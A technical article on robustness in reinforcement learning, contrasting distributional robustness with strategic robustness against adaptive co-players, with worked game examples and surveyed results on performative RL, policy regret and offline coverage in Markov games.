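# Distributional robustness and strategic robustness against adaptive co-players

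## What it means for a policy to be robust

A policy is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation the agent can encounter. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces policies by training agents with rewards. A policy that did well in training often does worse in use because conditions differ from those in the training data. Researchers call a policy robust if it still performs well despite such differences.

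A policy can be robust in two senses. It has distributional robustness if it does well across a range of situations fixed in advance. A warehouse robot that can lift any box between one and ten kilograms has a modest form of this. A policy has strategic robustness if it does well against other agents whose behaviour depends on the policy. A poker player who never bluffs lacks this, because an opponent who notices will start folding to that player's bets. The two are easy to confuse in formulas, because both are usually written as maximising a minimum, and in some games they are the same.

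### Agents, games and guarantees

The standard model of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An MDP is a reasonable model of a commuter driving home on an empty road. The state is the car's position and the colour of the lights, the actions are the turns, the transition probabilities describe how the lights change, and the reward is minus the time spent. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole trip, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

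Put other drivers on the road and the model becomes a Markov game, an MDP with several agents whose joint actions determine transitions and rewards. Any other agent in the same environment is a co-player, whether opponent or partner. From the seat of one driver $i$ the game still looks like an MDP, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out its transition probabilities:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

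Here $T$ gives the true transition probabilities, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone else, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of co-player $j$. The co-players' policies are therefore part of what the driver treats as the environment's dynamics. While those policies stay fixed, the driver faces an ordinary MDP. When they change, the dynamics the driver faces change too, even though $T$ stays the same.

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest payoff against the other agents' given policies, such as the fastest way home given the routes everyone else takes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. Drivers' routes form a Nash equilibrium when no driver could save time by switching routes alone. In a zero-sum game, such as a penalty kick, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can also gain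 or lose together. For example, when two people reach a doorway at the same time, both lose if they collide and both gain if one of them waits.

The security value is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever its co-players do. For someone driving to catch a plane, it is the earliest arrival time they can guarantee however other people drive. A policy that achieves the security value can differ greatly from an equilibrium policy. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter at the kerb. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The car's best Nash equilibrium is to maintain speed while the family waits. If the car maintains speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. The car's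 security policy is to stop and the family's is to wait, so if both play safe, the car stops and the family doesn't cross.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such games

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \sigma) = v^*$$

where $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the first player's expected return when the players use policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. The security value and the equilibrium value are then one number, and an equilibrium policy earns at least $v^*$ against anybody. Both sides must be free to randomise for this to hold. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, like a goalkeeper who knows that a kicker shoots left half the time and still has to guess about this shot.

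A kicker who always shoots left gives that protection away, and exploitability measures how much. For a fixed policy $\pi$ in a zero-sum game, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall as

$$v^* - \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma),$$

the distance by which a best-responding opponent can push the policy below the value of the game. It is zero exactly when the policy achieves the security value.

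In self-play, a policy trains by playing against itself. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but that in other games, such as poker, it can cycle and end with a policy that is easy to exploit.

### Three things to maximise

Let $J(\pi, z)$ now stand for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in situation $z$. The situation may be a physical fact, such as the friction of a floor, or the behaviour of a co-player. The simplest objective is the highest expected return under one distribution $P$ of situations:

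$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[J(\pi, z)] \qquad \text{(average objective)}$$

Domain randomisation, a common way to train robots, aims for good average performance across many simulated worlds. The designer builds a simulator with adjustable settings and draws new values for them at the start of each training episode. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) writes the goal as an expectation over parameters such as masses, friction coefficients and the way soft material deforms. Designers hope that a policy able to cope with all the simulated worlds will also cope with the real one, as if it were another draw. This requires the real world to be among the possible draws. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states this assumption explicitly, requiring the distribution to give the true parameters a probability above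 zero.

The method has worked well on real robots, with some limitations. According to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a detector trained in 2017 only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, engineers working on four-legged robots found that randomising the dynamics was not enough by itself. They first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what they still did not know.

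A policy that does well on average across simulated worlds could still do very badly in the real one. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which it does not. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs, assume that the real world is one of them, and measure how much return the trained policy loses there compared with the best policy for that world. Over an episode of $H$ steps, this loss could be as large as $H$. They prove that it grows no faster than $\log^3 H$ with finitely many simulated worlds that differ clearly from one another, and roughly as $\sqrt{H}$ for broader classes, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes. This is partly because the loss in any one of $M$ equally weighted training worlds is at most $M$ times the average loss, and partly because a policy with memory can use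 its first steps to work out which world it is in and then act accordingly. The bounds also require every state to be reachable from every other in limited time. Chen and colleagues construct cases without this condition where the loss is proportional to $H$.

Only the agent adapts in this setting. The simulated friction does not change during an episode in response to the robot finding a good grip.

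The average objective takes $P$ at its word, and designers mostly estimate $P$ from limited data. A decision tuned closely to an estimate tends to profit from the estimate's errors, and the profit disappears in use. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions and maximises the expected return under the worst of them:

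$$\max_{\pi} \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[J(\pi, z)] \qquad \text{(fixed-set objective)}$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. They call the inner step, finding the worst distribution, "nature's subproblem", as if nature were a player. Modern uncertainty sets often contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution. One way to measure this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. When there are finitely many situations, it equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which makes it easy to reason about by hand. A radius of zero gives the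 average objective. If the set contains every distribution, only the worst case matters, an objective that Kuhn and colleagues warn can be too conservative for practical use.

Strategic robustness needs a different formula, because the situation is now a reply:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, \rho(\pi)) \qquad \text{(response objective)}$$

The response map $\rho$ takes the agent's policy to the behaviour its co-players adopt in response. The policy now appears twice because it governs the agent's own behaviour and also affects how its co-players behave.

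### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Take one throw of rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and suppose that the opponents in the training data play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ earns $p - s$ against rock, $s - r$ against paper and $r - p$ against scissors. Weighting these by the training population gives

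$$0.5(p - s) + 0.25(s - r) + 0.25(r - p) = 0.25(p - s).$$

The average objective therefore puts everything on paper and earns 0.25 per throw.

If up to 0.1 of the probability in the population can shift (a total variation radius of 0.1), the most harmful shift moves 0.1 from the opponent's action against which the policy does best to the action against which it does worst. This lowers the policy's average payoff by 0.1 times the gap between those two payoffs. Always playing paper earns +1 against rock and −1 against scissors, a gap of 2, so its guarantee is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 earns 2/3 against rock and −1/3 against either of the others. Its average against the training population is lower, at 1/6, but the gap is only 1, so its guarantee is higher, at 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, or about 0.067.

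No policy can guarantee more than 1/15. The permitted set includes a population that plays rock 2/5 of the time, paper 4/15 and scissors 1/3, since exactly 0.1 has moved away from rock. Against that population, rock and paper each earn 1/15 and scissors loses 2/15, so no mixture of the three earns more than 1/15.

Once the opponent learns that the policy plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, it can always play scissors. It then wins two-thirds of the throws and loses the rest, so the policy earns −1/3 on average. A policy that always plays paper would lose every throw to scissors and earn −1. Uniform play, which chooses each action with probability 1/3, earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does and is the only Nash equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors.

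| Policy | Against the training population | Guarantee if 0.1 may shift | Against an opponent who has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.067 | −0.333 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy is best in one column. The best choice also changes as the permitted shift $\delta$ grows. Up to $\delta = 1/12$, always playing paper remains best, with a guarantee of $1/4 - 2\delta$. Between 1/12 and 1/6, the mix of rock and paper is best, with a guarantee of $1/6 - \delta$, which reaches zero at $\delta = 1/6$. At that point, the permitted shift is just large enough to make the training population uniform, by moving 1/6 of the probability from rock and splitting it equally between paper and scissors. Every policy earns 0 against a uniform opponent, so once the set includes one, no policy can guarantee more than 0. Uniform play does guarantee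 0, and beyond 1/6 it is the only optimal policy, because any non-uniform policy loses to some population close to uniform.

In this game, an uncertainty set yields strategic robustness if it is large enough, and the required size is smaller than one might expect. A designer who chose $\delta = 0.2$ only to guard against sampling error in the training data would get a policy that no opponent can exploit. This holds even though the set excludes the opponent who always plays scissors, because including that opponent would require a shift of 0.75.

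The protection lowers the average payoff by 0.25 per throw for as long as the population stays as it was, and real opponents often play badly enough for this loss to matter. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) considers an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 throws. If those frequencies persist, always playing scissors averages 0.35 per throw, while equilibrium play averages zero. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) observes that people are poor at randomising and that competitive players study each other's habits for this reason.

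*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz et al., 2023) tested 43 programs, most of them entries in two competitions from around 2000, against one another in matches of 1,000 throws. It scored each program by its average return against the population and by the most it lost to any one member. Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match and lost 112 to the opponent that did best against it. Biopic averaged less, 196, but lost at most 37 to any opponent. Uniform random play averaged 0, because its expected return is 0 against every opponent.

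The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288 and lost fewer than 4 points to its worst opponent. A long match partly removes the trade-off because a policy can depend on the history of play. A program can start cautiously, look for patterns and exploit only what it finds. But the worst-opponent score covers only a pool of programs, none of them written specifically to beat Greenberg. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each of the 43 programs separately, the average loss rose from 316 to 420 points. A fixed pool of opponents, even a varied one, gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

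### What separates nature from an opponent

In distributionally robust optimisation, the set of distributions is fixed, but the worst distribution in it depends on the policy. In the example, the harmful shift is towards scissors if the policy always plays paper, and towards paper if it always plays rock. The worst case therefore changes with the policy, as an opponent's play can in a game, and nature in the formula is as well informed about the policy as an opponent who has studied it at length. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for robust MDPs, which apply the fixed-set objective to decisions over time, by stating that the adversary chooses "with knowledge of the controller's policy".

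One difference is who limits what the other side may do. In the fixed-set objective, the designer sets the limits before deployment. Wang and colleagues distinguish their model from an ordinary zero-sum game on this basis, since their adversary must stay within a predetermined set of transition probabilities. They also describe the designer's dilemma in choosing that set. A set that is too small misses changes that will occur, and one that is too large produces an overly cautious policy that guards against changes that never happen. Against a co-player, the limits come from the rules of the game and the co-player's own abilities. A rock-paper-scissors opponent has no reason to stay within 0.1 of the training population, and the fall from 1/15 to −1/3 results from the designer's assumption that it would.

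The other difference is that nature is defined to minimise the agent's return, while a co-player pursues its own reward. These objectives coincide in a two-player zero-sum game. So if the uncertainty set contains every opponent policy and the response map returns a best response, the fixed-set objective and the response objective both equal the security value.

In general-sum games, the policy with the best worst case can be very different from the policy that does best against a co-player who adapts to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. With the payoffs that Murphy uses, both get 0 if both stay and 6 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the uncertainty set contains everything the other driver might do. The worst case is then a driver who stays on course, and the best guarantee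 is 2, from swerving. Suppose instead that the other driver sees the policy and responds in their own interest. Against a driver who is certain to stay, they get 2 by swerving and 0 by staying, so they swerve, and the policy of staying on course gets 7. The worst case for staying was a driver who keeps going even though swerving would give them more. But the payoff of 7 depends on the other driver having seen the policy and caring about these payoffs, and it falls to 0 against any other driver who stays on course.

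## Co-players who respond to the policy

Co-players differ in how much they know about a policy and when they can act on that knowledge. Unless the response map $\rho$ is constant, the agent's environment depends on its policy, so data collected under one policy can mislead the agent about the environment it would face under another.

### Four ways to respond

A co-player can react within an episode, as when a driver brakes because a self-driving car edges into the lane. Co-players can also learn across episodes, as when commuters notice over several weeks that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Someone who obtains a copy of the car's software can retrain against a frozen policy, using as many simulated encounters as they can run. If the carmaker publishes the policy, other road users can choose a best response before they set out. Game theorists call this Stackelberg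 play, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower best-responds to it.

An MDP is stationary, so its transition probabilities don't change over time or with the agent's policy. It can represent a co-player who reacts within an episode if the state records what the co-player reacts to. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating the last $M$ rounds of play as the state. With two players and two actions each, there are $4^M$ such states, or 1,024 for a memory of five rounds.

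A stationary model can describe a co-player who learns across episodes only if the state includes what the co-player has learned. The agent usually cannot observe this, and it cannot restart the interaction to see how a different opening would have gone.

A co-player that retrains against the agent's policy, or that plays as a Stackelberg follower, settles on a reply to that policy. An MDP then describes the agent's environment correctly, but only for that policy, so a new policy needs a new MDP. A Stackelberg follower finds the best response by definition, while a retrained co-player finds as good a response as its training allows.

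### A co-player who copies the agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. When the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the co-player with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff is

$$3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4q - p(1+q).$$

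This falls as $p$ rises, whatever $q$ is, so defection is the best response to any fixed behaviour. A more varied training population would not change that, because defection is optimal on average against every mixture of fixed co-players and has the best worst case in every uncertainty set.

If the co-player copies the agent's policy, as a shop might adopt its rival's pricing rule, then $q = p$ and the payoff becomes $1 + 3p - p^2$. This rises from 1 at $p = 0$ to 3 at $p = 1$, so the best policy is to cooperate every time. The co-player then always cooperates too, and defecting against such a co-player would earn 5. An agent that retrains on data from this co-player will switch to defection, expecting to earn 5. The co-player then copies the switch, and the agent gets 1. More retraining doesn't change this, because defection is also the best response to defection.

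Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced names for the two policies in this example. They study agents whose policy changes the transition probabilities and rewards they face, whether through identifiable co-players or through a whole population, such as the users of a recommender system. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable if it is a best response to the behaviour it induces, and a policy $\pi_O$ is performatively optimal if it earns the most once its effect on others is counted:

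$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \rho(\pi_S)), \qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \rho(\pi)).$$

Defection is the only stable policy against the copier, but cooperation is the only optimal one. The difference in reward between stable and optimal policies can also be small. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where choosing one action more often lowers its reward and raises the other's. In that example, the optimal policy's reward exceeds a stable policy's by less than 1/32 per step.

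### Two kinds of regret

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that defects in all $T$ rounds gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of $T + 4$.

Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned. External regret holds the co-player's actual moves constant. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected $T - 1$ times. Against those same moves, an agent that always cooperated would have earned only 3, so always defecting has zero external regret. Policy regret lets the co-player respond to the alternative as well. Tit-for-tat would have answered constant cooperation with constant cooperation, for a total of $3T$, so the policy regret of always defecting is

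$$3T - (T + 4) = 2T - 4,$$

or 196 over 100 rounds.

By contrast, an agent that always cooperates has zero policy regret but external regret of $2T$, because defecting against a co-player who cooperated in every round would have earned $5T$. Liu and colleagues point out that when two players both follow tit-for-tat, their external regret also grows in proportion to $T$, and that two players who both drive their external regret per round to zero end up defecting.

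Policy regret depends on which alternatives the agent's policy is compared with. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns $3T + 2$ against tit-for-tat, so including such plans raises the regret of always defecting to $2T - 2$.

An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to cooperate here, because tit-for-tat reacts only to the previous round. If the state records the agent's last action, the game is an MDP with two states, and cooperating is optimal whenever a payoff in the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as one now. Without that action in the state, the agent can only estimate how often the co-player cooperates, and defection is the best response to any frequency.

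Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend policy regret to Markov games. The agent chooses a policy $\pi_t$ for each episode $t$, and the co-player's response map $\rho_t$ can depend on every policy the agent has used so far. The two regrets are then

$$\text{external} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ J(\pi, \rho_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)) - J(\pi_t, \rho_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)) \big],$$

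$$\text{policy} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ J(\pi, \rho_t(\pi, \dots, \pi)) - J(\pi_t, \rho_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)) \big].$$

The formulas differ only in which policies the co-player responds to in the first term. When the co-player best-responds to the current policy alone, the benchmark in the second formula is the payoff a Stackelberg leader would get.

### When an agent can learn how others respond

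If policy regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per episode, whereas if it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for every learner, there is a co-player with unlimited memory who makes policy regret grow in proportion to $T$. Their proof takes the policy that the learner is most likely to use in its first episode and constructs a co-player who punishes the learner for ever if it uses that policy then. In the prisoner's dilemma, this co-player would never forgive an opening defection, or would never forgive an opening cooperation. The learner cannot know which of the two it faces until it has made its opening move. Its external regret can still be zero, because it may be playing as well as possible against the punishment.

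A natural remedy is to assume that the co-player remembers only the last $m$ policies. This is a stronger assumption than that it remembers only recent events. A co-player who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round remembers just one round, yet after a single defection it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Liu and colleagues show that players who store information in their own actions in this way can make regret grow in proportion to $T$, even when everyone remembers only one round.

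A co-player with no memory can still be too hard to learn about if it changes its policy arbitrarily between episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show this with a co-player who switches among $L$ policies, in a game built from $S$ underlying states with $A$ actions for the learner. The learner's regret can be as high as order $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$. With ten states, four actions and ten policies, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is above a million. The proof uses ideas from earlier work on MDPs in which a hidden draw before each episode decides which of several environments the agent faces.

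They therefore also assume that the response map stays the same from episode to episode, but learning can still fail. Their counterexample works like a combination lock. The game passes through the same states whatever anyone does, and the agent receives a reward only if the co-player chooses one particular action at the end. The co-player does so only if the agent's policy is exactly $\pi^*$. Trying any other policy rules out only that policy, so the agent may have to try them all. With two actions, five states and four steps per episode, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, again more than a million.

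This co-player reads the policy itself, so it can tell apart two policies that always behave identically in play. A co-player who sees only actions could not, but the learner would still have $A^H$ possible sequences of actions to try over an episode of $H$ steps, which grows exponentially with $H$.

Learning is possible under a condition that Nguyen-Tang and Arora call consistency. If two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in a given state at a given step, the co-player must respond to both in the same way in that state at that step. The learner then has to estimate one response for each combination of step, state and action. In the example with a million policies, there are only 40 such combinations.

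The algorithm has policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against a consistent co-player who responds only to the current policy. It keeps a set of estimates of the transition probabilities and the co-player's responses that are compatible with the data, and plays the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable of these estimates. If the policy earns less than that, the new data rule out some of the overly optimistic estimates.

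A co-player with a longer memory keeps responding to the old policy for some time after the agent changes it. A second algorithm therefore discards the data from the first $m - 1$ episodes of each new policy before it starts to learn. Its regret also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound worsens if some states are rarely reached, since the agent sees few responses there (data coverage is the subject of the next section). Both algorithms use data efficiently but need a lot of computation, because they search through the whole set of policies, which is exponentially large.

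### Would a trained agent respond consistently?

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a co-player who pursues its own interests, because playing well against a known policy requires playing consistently. This seems wrong for co-players who plan ahead. Suppose a driver reaches a narrow bridge as another car approaches from the other end. The driver should enter only if the other car will reverse when they meet in the middle. Two policies for the other car can be identical while the driver is at the entrance and differ only in the middle. A consistent driver must make the same choice at the entrance against both policies, but a best-responding driver would enter against one and wait against the other.

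This objection only partly applies to zero-sum games. If the opponent always chooses the response that is worst for the agent, the benchmark in policy regret is the value of the game. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that an existing algorithm approaches that value with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ whatever the opponent does, so the agent does not need to predict responses in these games.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for games in which the players see only part of the state, with a smoothness condition in place of consistency. A co-player who knows the policy and has seen part of the game can assign probabilities to the agent's next action. The condition requires that if a change of policy alters these probabilities only slightly, the co-player's response also changes only slightly. The driver at the bridge violates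 this condition too, because the two policies give the same probabilities at the entrance but the driver responds to them differently.

Smoothness also fails for best responses in much simpler games. In chicken, suppose the agent stays on course with probability $x$ and the other driver knows it. The other driver gets $6 - 4x$ on average by swerving and $7 - 7x$ by staying, and so starts to swerve when $x$ passes 1/3. The agent's expected payoff then jumps from 1.33 to 6.33. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response also jumps, since a slight tilt towards paper makes an opponent play scissors every time, but the agent's expected payoff falls only slightly.

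Trained agents probably fall between these cases. A neural network that outputs probabilities can respond gradually to small changes in what it observes, while an opponent trained for long enough against a frozen policy should come close to a best response, which can change abruptly. If agents keep learning during deployment, their memory of past events also matters. Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past events decays exponentially, and note that several regularised learning algorithms behave this way. But one of their efficient algorithms needs the decay to be so strong that, in a two-player game, the history can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7. This rules out tit-for-tat, in which the history moves the probability of cooperation between 0 and 1.

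Arora allows memory to fade more slowly, but the algorithm must then wait longer before collecting data. If the co-player's impression of the agent after each episode is 90% the old impression and 10% the newest policy, then in a game of 10,000 episodes the algorithm must play each new policy 99 times before it starts to collect data. Frequent policy changes would therefore use up many episodes. But the algorithm chooses policies optimistically, so if it kept each one too long, it could stay with a bad one for most of the game. It therefore drops a policy as soon as the data contradict the model used to choose it.

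### Retraining until nothing changes

Developers often deploy a policy, collect data on how others behave, and retrain. Mandal and colleagues ask when repeating this leads to a stable policy. They assume that the environment's rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in how often the agent takes each action in each state. They also add a regularisation penalty of strength $\lambda$ for concentrating on a few states and actions, which limits how much the policy changes in response to each new environment. Under these assumptions, repeated retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective if $\lambda$ is large enough.

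The required $\lambda$ can be very large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, their formula gives a $\lambda$ of almost two million, while the return cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. A penalty that strong would make the agent almost ignore the rewards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much weaker penalty. In their grid-world experiments, the second agent is designed to respond smoothly, so the results don't show how retraining fares against a co-player whose best response changes abruptly.

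Other agents may also take time to adjust. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model an environment that depends on its own previous state as well as on the deployed policy, as when the users of an online platform slowly change their habits. They assume the influence of the past shrinks from round to round, so the environment settles if the policy stays the same. Retraining after every round can still converge, but if the influence of the previous environment rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the bound on the number of retrainings grows more than fivefold. The fastest method in their experiments instead kept each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, and also reused data from earlier rounds.

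The work above leads to a stable policy, which against the copier means mutual defection. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm deploys two slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and uses the difference in returns to estimate which way to move. Suppose an agent facing the copier cooperates half the time. If it treats the co-player's behaviour as fixed, its payoff changes at a rate of −1.5 as its probability of cooperating, $p$, rises, which favours defection. If it instead tries cooperating 40% and then 60% of the time, and the copier follows each time, its payoffs are 2.04 and 2.44, a rate of +2. The difference of 3.5 between the two rates is the benefit of making the co-player more cooperative. The same effect matters when an agent shapes a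 partner that is still learning, which a later section covers.

In general, following such estimates could leave the agent at a local optimum. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment is not too sensitive to the policy, this sensitivity changes smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a regulariser that rewards randomness outweighs the changes in the environment. For ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula can be satisfied only if transition probabilities change by less than about two millionths per unit of change in the policy, even if the agent visits all states equally often. The guarantee is more useful in games with a single state, which have no transitions to change.

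*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) achieves stability without any sensitivity assumption by drawing a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, there may be no single policy that is stable against a best-responding opponent. The opponent's best reply to any non-uniform policy would make the agent want to change it, and if the opponent replies to uniform play with rock, the agent would prefer paper. Suppose the agent instead draws with equal probability from three policies, each of which plays a different action 34% of the time and the other two 33% each. The opponent sees which policy was drawn and beats its most frequent action, so the agent loses 0.01 per throw on average. No fixed policy averages more than 0 against the three replies, so the agent could gain at most 0.01 per throw by deviating.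 Policies closer to uniform would reduce this gain toward zero.

In games with many steps, the result depends on which deviations are considered. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule, which shifts probability in each state towards actions with higher estimated value, always approaches local stability, even if the environment responds in jumps. The test for local stability weights a change of action by how often the current policies reach the state where it applies. The test for global stability compares the mixture with entirely different policies, which may reach other states.

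A version of his two-player example shows the difference. An agent must survive ten stages, choosing between two actions in each. One action is always safe and the other fails 20% of the time, and the co-player tosses a coin before the episode to decide which is which. An agent that picks at random in every stage survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Random choice is locally stable because changing the action in any one stage makes no difference on average, since the new action is as likely to be safe as the old one. But it is far from globally stable, because an agent that sticks to one action for all ten stages survives with probability $(1 + 0.8^{10})/2$, or 55%.

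To approach global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities all lie within some distance of a common reference, though they may change abruptly within that range. The resulting guarantee leaves a gap that more learning may not close. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of 0.01, the guarantee bounds this gap at 9, when the return cannot exceed 10. His lower bound for learners with a limited number of sampled trajectories is about 0.01 for the same values, so the unavoidable gap could be far smaller than 9.

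Neither notion accounts for how a deviating policy would change others' behaviour. So even if an agent facing the copier can mix policies freely, the only stable mixture is to defect every time, which gives a payoff of 1.

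## What training must cover when opponents can deviate

Training data have good coverage if they include the states and actions that matter after deployment. Good coverage is harder to get when co-players respond to the policy, because the trained policy then affects which states will matter.

### The moving-target argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Co-players help decide which states the agent reaches.
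2. What they do depends on the policy that the agent deploys.
3. The agent's training data come from play under earlier policies.
4. A learned policy is unreliable in states unlike those in its training data.

If all four hold, a new policy can lead co-players to steer the agent into states that its data barely cover. Suppose a chess program keeps losing in one opening, and its developers retrain it until it plays that opening well. Its opponents then choose other openings that it has rarely seen. The developers can collect games in those openings and retrain the program, but the opponents can switch again.

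The argument doesn't apply where any of its four premises is false, as with two runners in separate lanes, who can't affect each other's position. Even where all four hold, they show only that the data can miss something important. To find out how much the data must include, theorists study offline learning, in which a learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more.

### From one policy to every deviation

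Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there at a given step, and let $d^{\rho}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the policy that collected the data. The data cover $\pi$ if

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\rho}(s,a)} < \infty \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

so that everything $\pi$ might do has some chance of appearing in the data. The size of the ratio also matters. If it is 100 in some state, the data include that state a hundred times less often than $\pi$ visits it.

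A single agent needs only data that cover an optimal policy. It can then learn by pessimism, valuing each action at the lowest level consistent with the data and choosing the best. Suppose there are three routes to work and a commuter has data on two of them, including the fastest. A pessimistic commuter assumes that the third route is terrible and takes the faster of the other two. The assumption may be wrong, but it does no harm because the fastest route is in the data.

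Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, ask what the equivalent is for two players with opposed interests. Let $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium, with $\mu^*$ for player 1 and $\nu^*$ for player 2. They compare three conditions:

- **Single-strategy coverage:** the data cover the equilibrium pair $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$.
- **Unilateral coverage:** the data cover $(\mu, \nu^*)$ and $(\mu^*, \nu)$ for every $\mu$ and every $\nu$, so they include whatever can happen when one player deviates and the other doesn't.
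- **Uniform coverage:** the data include every pair of actions in every state at every step.

Two games that differ in one payoff show that single-strategy coverage is not enough. In both, player 1 chooses a row to maximize the payoff, and player 2 chooses a column to minimize it.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The data contain unlimited examples of every combination except $(a_2, b_1)$. In game 1, the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$, since player 1 would get 0 by switching to $a_2$ and player 2 would concede 0.5 by switching to $b_2$. In game 2, the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$, since player 1 would get only 0.5 by switching to $a_1$ and player 2 would concede 1 by switching to $b_1$. The data include each game's equilibrium, but they are the same for both games, so no learner can determine which game it is in.

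Pessimism doesn't help here. The data show that $(a_2, b_2)$ pays 0.75, but whether $a_2$ guarantees player 1 0.75 depends on its payoff against $b_1$. A pessimistic player 1 assumes that payoff is 0 and plays $a_1$, which guarantees 0.25. This is optimal in game 1 but gives up 0.5 in game 2, whose value is 0.75.

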